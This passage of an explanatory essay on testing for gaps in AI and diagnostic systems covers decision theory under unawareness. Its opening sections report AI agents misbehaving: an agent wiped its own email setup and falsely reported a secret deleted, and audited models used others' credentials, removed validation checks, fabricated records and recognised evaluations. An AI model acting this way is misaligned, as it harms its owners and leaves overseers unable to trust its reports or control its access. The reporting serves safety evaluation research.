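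The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes 11 cases in detail. In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. This would have looked like a success if the owner had not checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

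Shapira and colleagues also judge that their agents were at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at this level can carry out well-defined tasks but cannot reliably recognise when a situation exceeds its competence. An agent at level 3 can recognise this and hand the situation over to a person.

The study reports 11 cases but does not estimate how often the agents fail. The agents were also early prototypes with technical faults of their own. But the cases are enough to show that agents set up this way can fail in the ways described. The paper also reports unsuccessful attempts, which gives later testers some idea of what the searchers tried.

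Developers can also have other AI systems do the probing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways of checking whether models behave as their developers intend: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and *adversarial auditing*. Fixed tests help developers compare models and notice when an old problem returns, but each one covers a risk that somebody already knew about. In adversarial auditing, AI agents with a large computing budget look for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the audits found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing validation checks that held up their progress, and making up records without telling the user. As РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do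 not show how often such failures occur in real use.

Results from one method can be used in another. In a July 2026 post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes turning failures observed in internal use into new adversarial tests. Models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in later use. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

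Automated auditors can probe far more often than people, but keeping the final check independent takes care. In a 2025 audit, Anthropic ran 50 automated investigations, each about 100 turns long, on each of several OpenAI models. The summary *openai findings* lists among its limitations that the scenarios were rather artificial and that Anthropic's own Claude models did much of the summarising and scoring. If the auditor and the scorer come from the same family of models, the scorer may also miss failures that the auditor would never test for.

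### Models that recognise a test

The diagnostic program gives the same output for the same file whether it comes from a patient or a tester, but a language model may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test. According to Infobae, OpenAI says its models recognise tests more often with each generation. Stronger models more easily notice invented data or inconsistencies in simulated tools' responses, even in simulations based on real conversations. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* reports OpenAI's related warning that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

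According to Infobae, a study that the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026 compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better during a test than in real use. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

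The models' success seemed to depend more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they recognised that it was a test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, in which case ignoring the warning might look like the right answer. The wrong guess may not have caused the failures, because the models may have guessed wrongly in the more confusing cases. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

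A failure found in a recognisable test may therefore be rare in real use, and a success may not predict success there. Comparing the same kind of case in both settings, as Hsu and Arnesen did, shows whether a particular test overstates or understates how often failures occur in real use. But this works only for kinds of case that someone has already thought to compare.

### When the search finds nothing

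If 1,000 random probes find no confident errors, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that such errors occur at a rate of no more than about 0.3 per cent. This applies only to probes from the same source. Testers who have never heard of mosquitoes arriving by plane can write thousands of malaria cases without including one caused that way. Team members should therefore differ in what they know. A vet, for instance, is more likely than a heart specialist to ask about parrots. Most groups of testers are less varied than that. The 20 researchers in the *Agents of Chaos* study, for example, were members of one laboratory and interested collaborators.

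Even trying every possible input may not reveal a gap. A diagnostic program that takes only ten yes-or-no answers has 1,024 possible inputs, so a team could check each one against one patient. If none of the ten questions is about contact with birds, the team could find every diagnosis correct and still not notice that the program cannot tell psittacosis from other pneumonias.

An unsuccessful search for a fault is evidence that the fault is absent, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find it. Suppose the developers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the program has a certain kind of fault. If the testers would find such a fault 80 per cent of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. If they would find it only 5 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 49 per cent. Developers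 can estimate the testers' success rate by withholding a known disease from training without telling them, but the testers will probably do worse on gaps that nobody has thought of.

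## Acting when gaps are suspected and revising when one is found

A clinic has to treat patients while the search for gaps in its program continues. A new drug may have an effect that nobody has described, and the doctors have to decide how much this possibility should count against using the drug. If someone later discovers the effect, the doctors have to decide which of their earlier conclusions still hold.

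### The utility of an outcome that nobody can describe

Standard decision theory gives each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is. It multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds the products for each act, and recommends the act with the highest total. An outcome that nobody can describe seems to have neither number. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2014) supply both by adding an abstract consequence, x, to the known ones. It means "none of the above" and resembles the catch-all hypothesis, but it stands for an unlisted result of an act.

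In their example, each of two medications can succeed, fail or produce x, so there are nine states, one for each pair of results. A patient may believe that years of use have revealed everything the older medication can do. She then gives probability 0 to every state in which it produces x, while allowing that the new one might. A model with only success and failure as outcomes cannot represent this difference.

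Karni and Vierø prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with one extra number for the utility of the indescribable prize x. A high value reflects excitement about the unknown, and a low value reflects fear. The axioms involve only bets that someone could settle, so x can be a prize only in states where some act produces it. In other states, nobody would have x to hand over.

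Suppose success has utility 100 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds with probability 0.7 and never produces x, so its expected utility is 70. The new drug produces x with probability r, and otherwise succeeds with probability 0.8. If u is the utility of x, the new drug's expected utility is 80(1 − r) + ru.

| Probability of x | New drug if u = 50 | If u = 0 | If u = −100 | New drug is better if u is above |
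|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 79.4 | 78.4 | 76.4 | −420 |
| 0.05 | 78.5 | 76 | 71 | −120 |
| 0.10 | 77 | 72 | 62 | −20 |
| 0.20 | 74 | 64 | 44 | 30 |

With a reserve of 0.02, the old drug is better only if the unknown outcome is assumed to be extremely bad, but with a reserve of 0.20 it is better even if that outcome is no worse than an ordinary failure.

The third row also shows how an observer could detect that someone suspects a gap. If u is −100, the patient takes the old drug. But the new drug succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so she would bet on the new one if she could win money by betting on one drug's success. These choices would be inconsistent if she considered only success and failure. Karni and Vierø describe this pattern as evidence that she has a further outcome in mind.

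Their theorem shows how to infer an attitude towards the unknown from choices, but not that the attitude is reasonable. A clinic could estimate r from how often earlier new drugs had unforeseen effects. Estimating u is much harder, for the same reason that a log of past diagnoses does not show how harmful an unseen disease could be. The same calculation works for outcomes that people know about but forgot to list, a case Karni and Vierø treat as a close analogue. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to decisions with long time horizons.

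### Whether caution is rational

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson discuss a larger decision of this kind, whether to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. It may seem reckless to go ahead merely because the known possibilities have positive expected utility, and one might conclude that a cautious person has to reject expected utility as a guide.

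Steele and Stefánsson reply that caution is compatible with maximising expected utility. They add a column headed "??" to the decision table, for possibilities that the decision maker cannot yet specify but expects may become clear later. An option can then look good on the named columns but bad overall. In the drug example with r at 0.1 and u at −100, the new drug has an expected utility of 80 on the known outcomes, compared with 70 for the alternative, but this falls to 62 once x is included.

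The extra column can also count in favour of an option. For example, people go to film festivals partly to discover kinds of film they have never heard of. Steele and Stefánsson suggest using past experience to judge when to expect surprises, which are more likely in new or complex situations. They also cite a result by John Quiggin that, in his framework, becoming aware of more possibilities is worth more to more risk-averse people, which gives cautious people a reason to do research before they act.

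This defence permits caution but doesn't require it, because the alternative has an extra column too. A planet that nobody cools will also reach conditions without precedent, and a patient who refuses the new drug still has a disease that may surprise her doctors. If both drugs had the same probability r of producing x, with the same utility u, the new drug would have the higher expected utility whenever r is below 1, since 80(1 − r) + ru is then greater than 70(1 − r) + ru. The general fact that something is missing therefore favours the old drug only if surprises are more likely or worse with the new one.

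### Abstaining, referring, keeping options open and leaving a margin

When a clinic cannot estimate r or u, it can still choose policies that limit the damage from a gap.

| Policy | When it helps | A case it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain from acting | Doing nothing is fairly safe | Untreated malaria |
| Refer the case to someone with a different model | The other person knows something the program lacks | A disease that nobody has described |
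| Prefer acts that can be undone | The harm appears while there is still time to stop | A side effect that appears ten years later |
| Keep a margin | The harm grows with something the clinic controls, such as the dose | An allergy to the smallest dose |

Abstaining has consequences. A language model that answers "I don't know" to a trivia question does little harm, but when a program declines to diagnose a feverish child, someone else still has to make the decision. The program should therefore come with a rule about who takes over. That person, like the team that tests the program, should know things that the program's records leave out.

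Reversibility can make a risky act worth trying. Take the case where the new drug is worth 62 and the old one 70. Suppose that half of the unforeseen effects would appear in the first week, and that a patient who then switched drugs would do as well as if she had started on the old one. The new drug's value becomes

72 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.05 × (−100) = 70.5

This is slightly more than 70, so a supervised trial is now the better choice. The calculation depends on how soon an unknown effect would appear, which the clinic can only judge from other drugs.

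A safety margin works even when no one has identified the gap. If a drug has been safe up to 10 units a day, a limit of 5 protects a patient with an undiscovered condition that doubles the drug's concentration in her blood. But if patients need 8 units to recover, the same limit prevents them from recovering.

### Inverse reward design

Two proposals from AI research build caution into an agent. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot whose designer writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes. The designer tests the rule on maps with grass and dirt but never considers lava. The rule therefore includes no penalty for lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive through it.

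The robot treats the written rule as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rules that produce good behaviour in the test environments. The test maps had no lava, so every possible score for lava fits the evidence equally well. The robot therefore rules out none of these scores and plans for the worst one.

The same reasoning applies to a program that recommends treatments. Suppose its designer subtracts one point for each day of illness and tests the program only on men. The designer assigns no score for a drug reaching an unborn child, so the tests are compatible with any score for this from −100 to 100. For a pregnant patient, drug A takes three days to work and reaches the child, while drug B takes five days and does not. Under the written rule, A scores −3 and B scores −5, so A ranks higher. In the worst case, A scores −103 and B still scores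 −5, so the cautious program recommends B.

In experiments, the cautious robots entered lava much less often than one that followed the written rule. The method has no general proof of safety. It avoids a feature only if the tests did not settle the feature's value, the robot's model allows for bad values, and a safer plan exists. It would also avoid an untested feature that was beneficial.

Most importantly, the robot must already be able to detect the feature that the designer overlooked. In the lava example, it could distinguish lava from dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a version without a label for lava, where the robot had only sensor readings, but those readings still differed between types of terrain. If a program's inputs omit contact with birds, the method cannot make the program cautious about such contact.

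### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to a list of models of its environment and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It judges each plan by the worst result that any selected model predicts. If the models have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the agent selects two of them when β is 0.8 and all four when β is 0.99. It can also let a mentor, such as a human doctor, choose the action.

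Their main safety result concerns events without precedent, such as giving a patient two drugs that nobody has ever combined. They assume that for every model on the list, the list also contains a variant that makes the same predictions until such an event happens, and then predicts no further reward. Observations made before the event cannot distinguish the two, so a variant of the true model that starts with a thousandth of its probability keeps that ratio however much the agent learns. With β above about 0.999, the agent keeps taking the variant into account, and so has a reason not to cause the event.

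Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid causing an unprecedented event of a given kind, with probability as close to 1 as desired, and that its designers don't need to specify the event. The agent also eventually performs at least about as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so the mentor may still cause such an event.

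The proof assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's models. Otherwise, the agent could become confident in false models that all omit the same danger, and even the most pessimistic of them might be too optimistic. The agent can therefore handle events that nobody thought to warn it about, provided that its models can represent them.

### Keeping the old ratios

Eventually someone may identify the missing possibility. A program that gave influenza 0.6 and bacterial pneumonia 0.4 then has to make room for a newly described virus. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such changes, known as *awareness growth*: the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. If the new virus gets 0.2, the old diseases share the remaining 0.8:

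- Influenza: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
- Bacterial pneumonia: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The ratio is 3 to 2 before and after. The rule gets its name from running ordinary updating backwards. If the program later ruled out the new virus, Bayes' rule would restore 0.6 and 0.4.

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It also leaves open what happens to a reserve for possibilities that are still unnamed. In their later theory, Karni and Vierø allow a discovery to reduce the reserve, increase it or leave it unchanged. Explorers who found new regions of the Earth had fewer left to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up questions that nobody had asked before. If the reserve starts at 0.1 and the new virus gets 0.2, the possible results include:

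| After the discovery, the reserve | Influenza | Bacterial pneumonia | New virus | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Stays the same | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Grows | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

All three keep the ratio of 3 to 2, so the program's developers need another basis for choosing among them, such as the number of recent surprises.

Adding a possibility differs from splitting an old one. If the program learns to distinguish influenza A from influenza B, it might divide influenza's 0.6 into 0.36 and 0.24 and leave bacterial pneumonia at 0.4. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call splitting "refinement" and adding "expansion". The same change can be either, depending on the state space. Adding Lyme disease is an expansion for a program that assumes each patient has exactly one disease, but a refinement for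 one that treats each disease as separately present or absent.

De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that awareness growth is always refinement, because it means becoming able to tell more possibilities apart. On that view, standard Bayesianism can accommodate it. Steele and Stefánsson object that treating every addition as splitting a catch-all misdescribes someone who never suspected anything was missing.

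### Mahtani's counterexamples

The rule can contradict itself if we apply it to every description of the old possibilities. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021), the philosopher Anna Mahtani imagines a visitor to a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. The visitor hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it is either the landlord or Bob, so "it is Bob" and "it is a tenant" have the same probability. Then it occurs to her there may be another tenant. If she gives this possibility a positive probability, she cannot keep both the ratio of landlord to Bob and the ratio of landlord to tenant.

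The diagnostic program has the same problem. If influenza is the only viral infection on its list, "influenza" and "viral infection" both start with probability 0.6. If the program keeps the ratio of influenza to bacterial pneumonia, it gets the figures above, with bacterial pneumonia at 0.32 and viral infection at 0.68. If it instead keeps the ratio of viral to bacterial infection, bacterial pneumonia stays at 0.4 and influenza falls to 0.4. The doctor's decision about antibiotics may depend on which ratio the program keeps.

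Splitting causes similar trouble. In another of Mahtani's examples, someone thinks every ten-pence coin has a lion on its tails side, then learns that some have Stonehenge instead. The ratio of heads to tails should stay the same, so the ratio of heads to lion has to change.

One response is to apply the rule only to a chosen set of basic sentences. The program would then keep the ratios between named diseases and calculate the probability of "viral infection" from them. This restores consistency, but the answer depends on which sentences the developers treat as basic.

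### When a new possibility changes the evidence

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule can fail even for basic sentences, because a new possibility may change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late. He suspects an affair. When another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for him, an affair seems less likely to him relative to an ordinary friendship. In another example, special relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in different claims about the speed of light.

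A medical version shows how this works. Suppose that influenza and a bacterial throat infection are equally probable before a test. The influenza test is positive for 90 per cent of patients with influenza and 10 per cent of those with the throat infection, so after a positive result influenza has probability 0.9. The doctor then realises that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case they always give a positive result. If she puts the chance of contamination before the test at 0.5, a positive result has probability

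- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 for influenza
- 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 for the throat infection.

The probability of influenza is now 0.95/(0.95 + 0.55), or about 0.63. Influenza has gone from 9 times as probable as the throat infection to about 1.7 times, because contamination weakens the evidence that distinguished them.

Defenders of the rule could say that the change happens in two steps. First the doctor becomes aware that strips can be contaminated, which doesn't change the ratio, and then she learns something about how contamination affects the evidence. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, since nothing happens between the steps that she could learn from. The description fits software better, because developers may add a symbol first and set its probabilities later. But describing the change this way makes the rule much less useful, because the program's final probabilities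 don't have to satisfy it.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give two conditions that are jointly sufficient for the rule to hold when a possibility is added. The first is that the probabilities of the two old hypotheses, assuming none of the new possibilities is true, stay the same. The second is that the new possibilities either exclude both hypotheses or leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. A newly described virus meets the second condition if each patient has exactly one disease, but contaminated strips do not meet it. In Karni and Vierø's model, added states always exclude the old ones, so these counterexamples do not refute their theorem.

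### Other arguments and recent replies

Bayes' rule has several independent justifications. One, the *Dutch book argument*, shows that anyone who plans to respond to evidence in another way can be led to accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks whether these arguments also work for awareness growth, when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. He finds that arguments that agree on how to respond to evidence support different rules for awareness growth, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

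The Dutch book argument, for example, concerns a plan made in advance. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people cannot always plan for awareness growth, because they may not expect it and cannot foresee all its details. They can do more when they expect it. In a seminar abstract, Stefánsson writes that there are almost no general constraints on how we respond to awareness growth, but "surprisingly strict constraints" on how we may expect to respond. The book's principle, Awareness Reflection, requires people's present probabilities to match the average of those they expect to have later. If the developers expect the next version of the program to give influenza a probability of 0.5 on average for patients like this one, they have no good reason to let the present version give 0.6.

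A more recent criticism is that an incomplete list may be a reason to distrust the old probabilities themselves. In a preliminary note, *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) considers someone choosing between two sets of probabilities. She has 90 per cent confidence in a set that gives p a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent confidence in one that gives it 2/3. She acts on the set she trusts more.

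Now she becomes aware of a new question, q. Each old set can be extended in many ways that keep the ratio of p to not-p. Suppose she considers ten extensions of the first set, with 9 per cent confidence in each, and one extension of the second, with 10 per cent. The most trusted single option is now an extension of the second set, so her probability for p jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. Every extension obeys reverse Bayesianism, but an observer would think she had broken the rule. (The note's own figures for the last extension give p 3/4, which does not match the 2/3 it starts from, but correcting this does not affect the argument.)

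The jump depends on her acting on only one set. If she averaged the sets, p would have a probability of about 0.52 both before and after. Even so, Schipper's example is a useful warning for developers who compare several versions of a model and deploy the one with the highest score. Creating many variants of one version can make another win without any new evidence in its favour.

Reverse Bayesianism still works as a default for adding a disease to a list of mutually exclusive diagnoses. Before relying on it, developers should check whether the new possibility affects the evidence for the old ones.

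### Which conclusions to check again

Suppose that the clinic adds Lyme disease to its program. A laboratory culture that established tuberculosis in an earlier patient is as good as before. Other conclusions relied on the old list:

- *Diagnoses by elimination.* The program may have chosen influenza because every other listed disease fitted worse.
- *Readings of evidence that the new disease could also explain.* A rash that once pointed to an allergy may now point to Lyme disease.
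- *Negative answers that assumed a complete list.* "No infection that needs antibiotics" may have meant only that none of the 40 diseases was such an infection.
- *Settings that developers chose using the old output.* A confidence threshold that worked for 40 diseases may not work for 41.

A discovery can also eliminate an old possibility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend reverse Bayesianism to allow for this. For example, research on a new virus may show that a supposed rare form of influenza on the list was really that virus. The program should then set the old entry's probability to 0, whatever its previous ratio to the others.

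To find the affected conclusions, the program needs a record of what each one depended on. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, which stores the reasons for each belief so that a program can withdraw the belief when those reasons no longer hold. If the program had recorded "no malaria, because no travel", the developers could find every such patient once they learned about the airport mosquito. A neural network keeps no such record, so the developers would have to run all the old files through the corrected version and compare the results.

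The comparison also helps the developers judge the repair. If the diagnosis changes for 60 of the clinic's 2,000 patients, and 40 of these had a rash or a tick bite, the developers should find out why the other 20 diagnoses changed. They should also test the new version on patients whose records they didn't use in the repair.

A successful repair closes only the gap that someone found. If four of the 50 patients with unlisted diseases in the clinic's original log had Lyme disease, adding it to the program's list reduces the share of patients with unlisted diseases from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. The addition may also create a new confident error. Southern tick-associated rash illness, whose cause is unknown, produces a rash very similar to that of Lyme disease. For a patient with this illness, the old program might have given no disease a high probability, but the repaired one may give Lyme disease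 a probability of 0.98.
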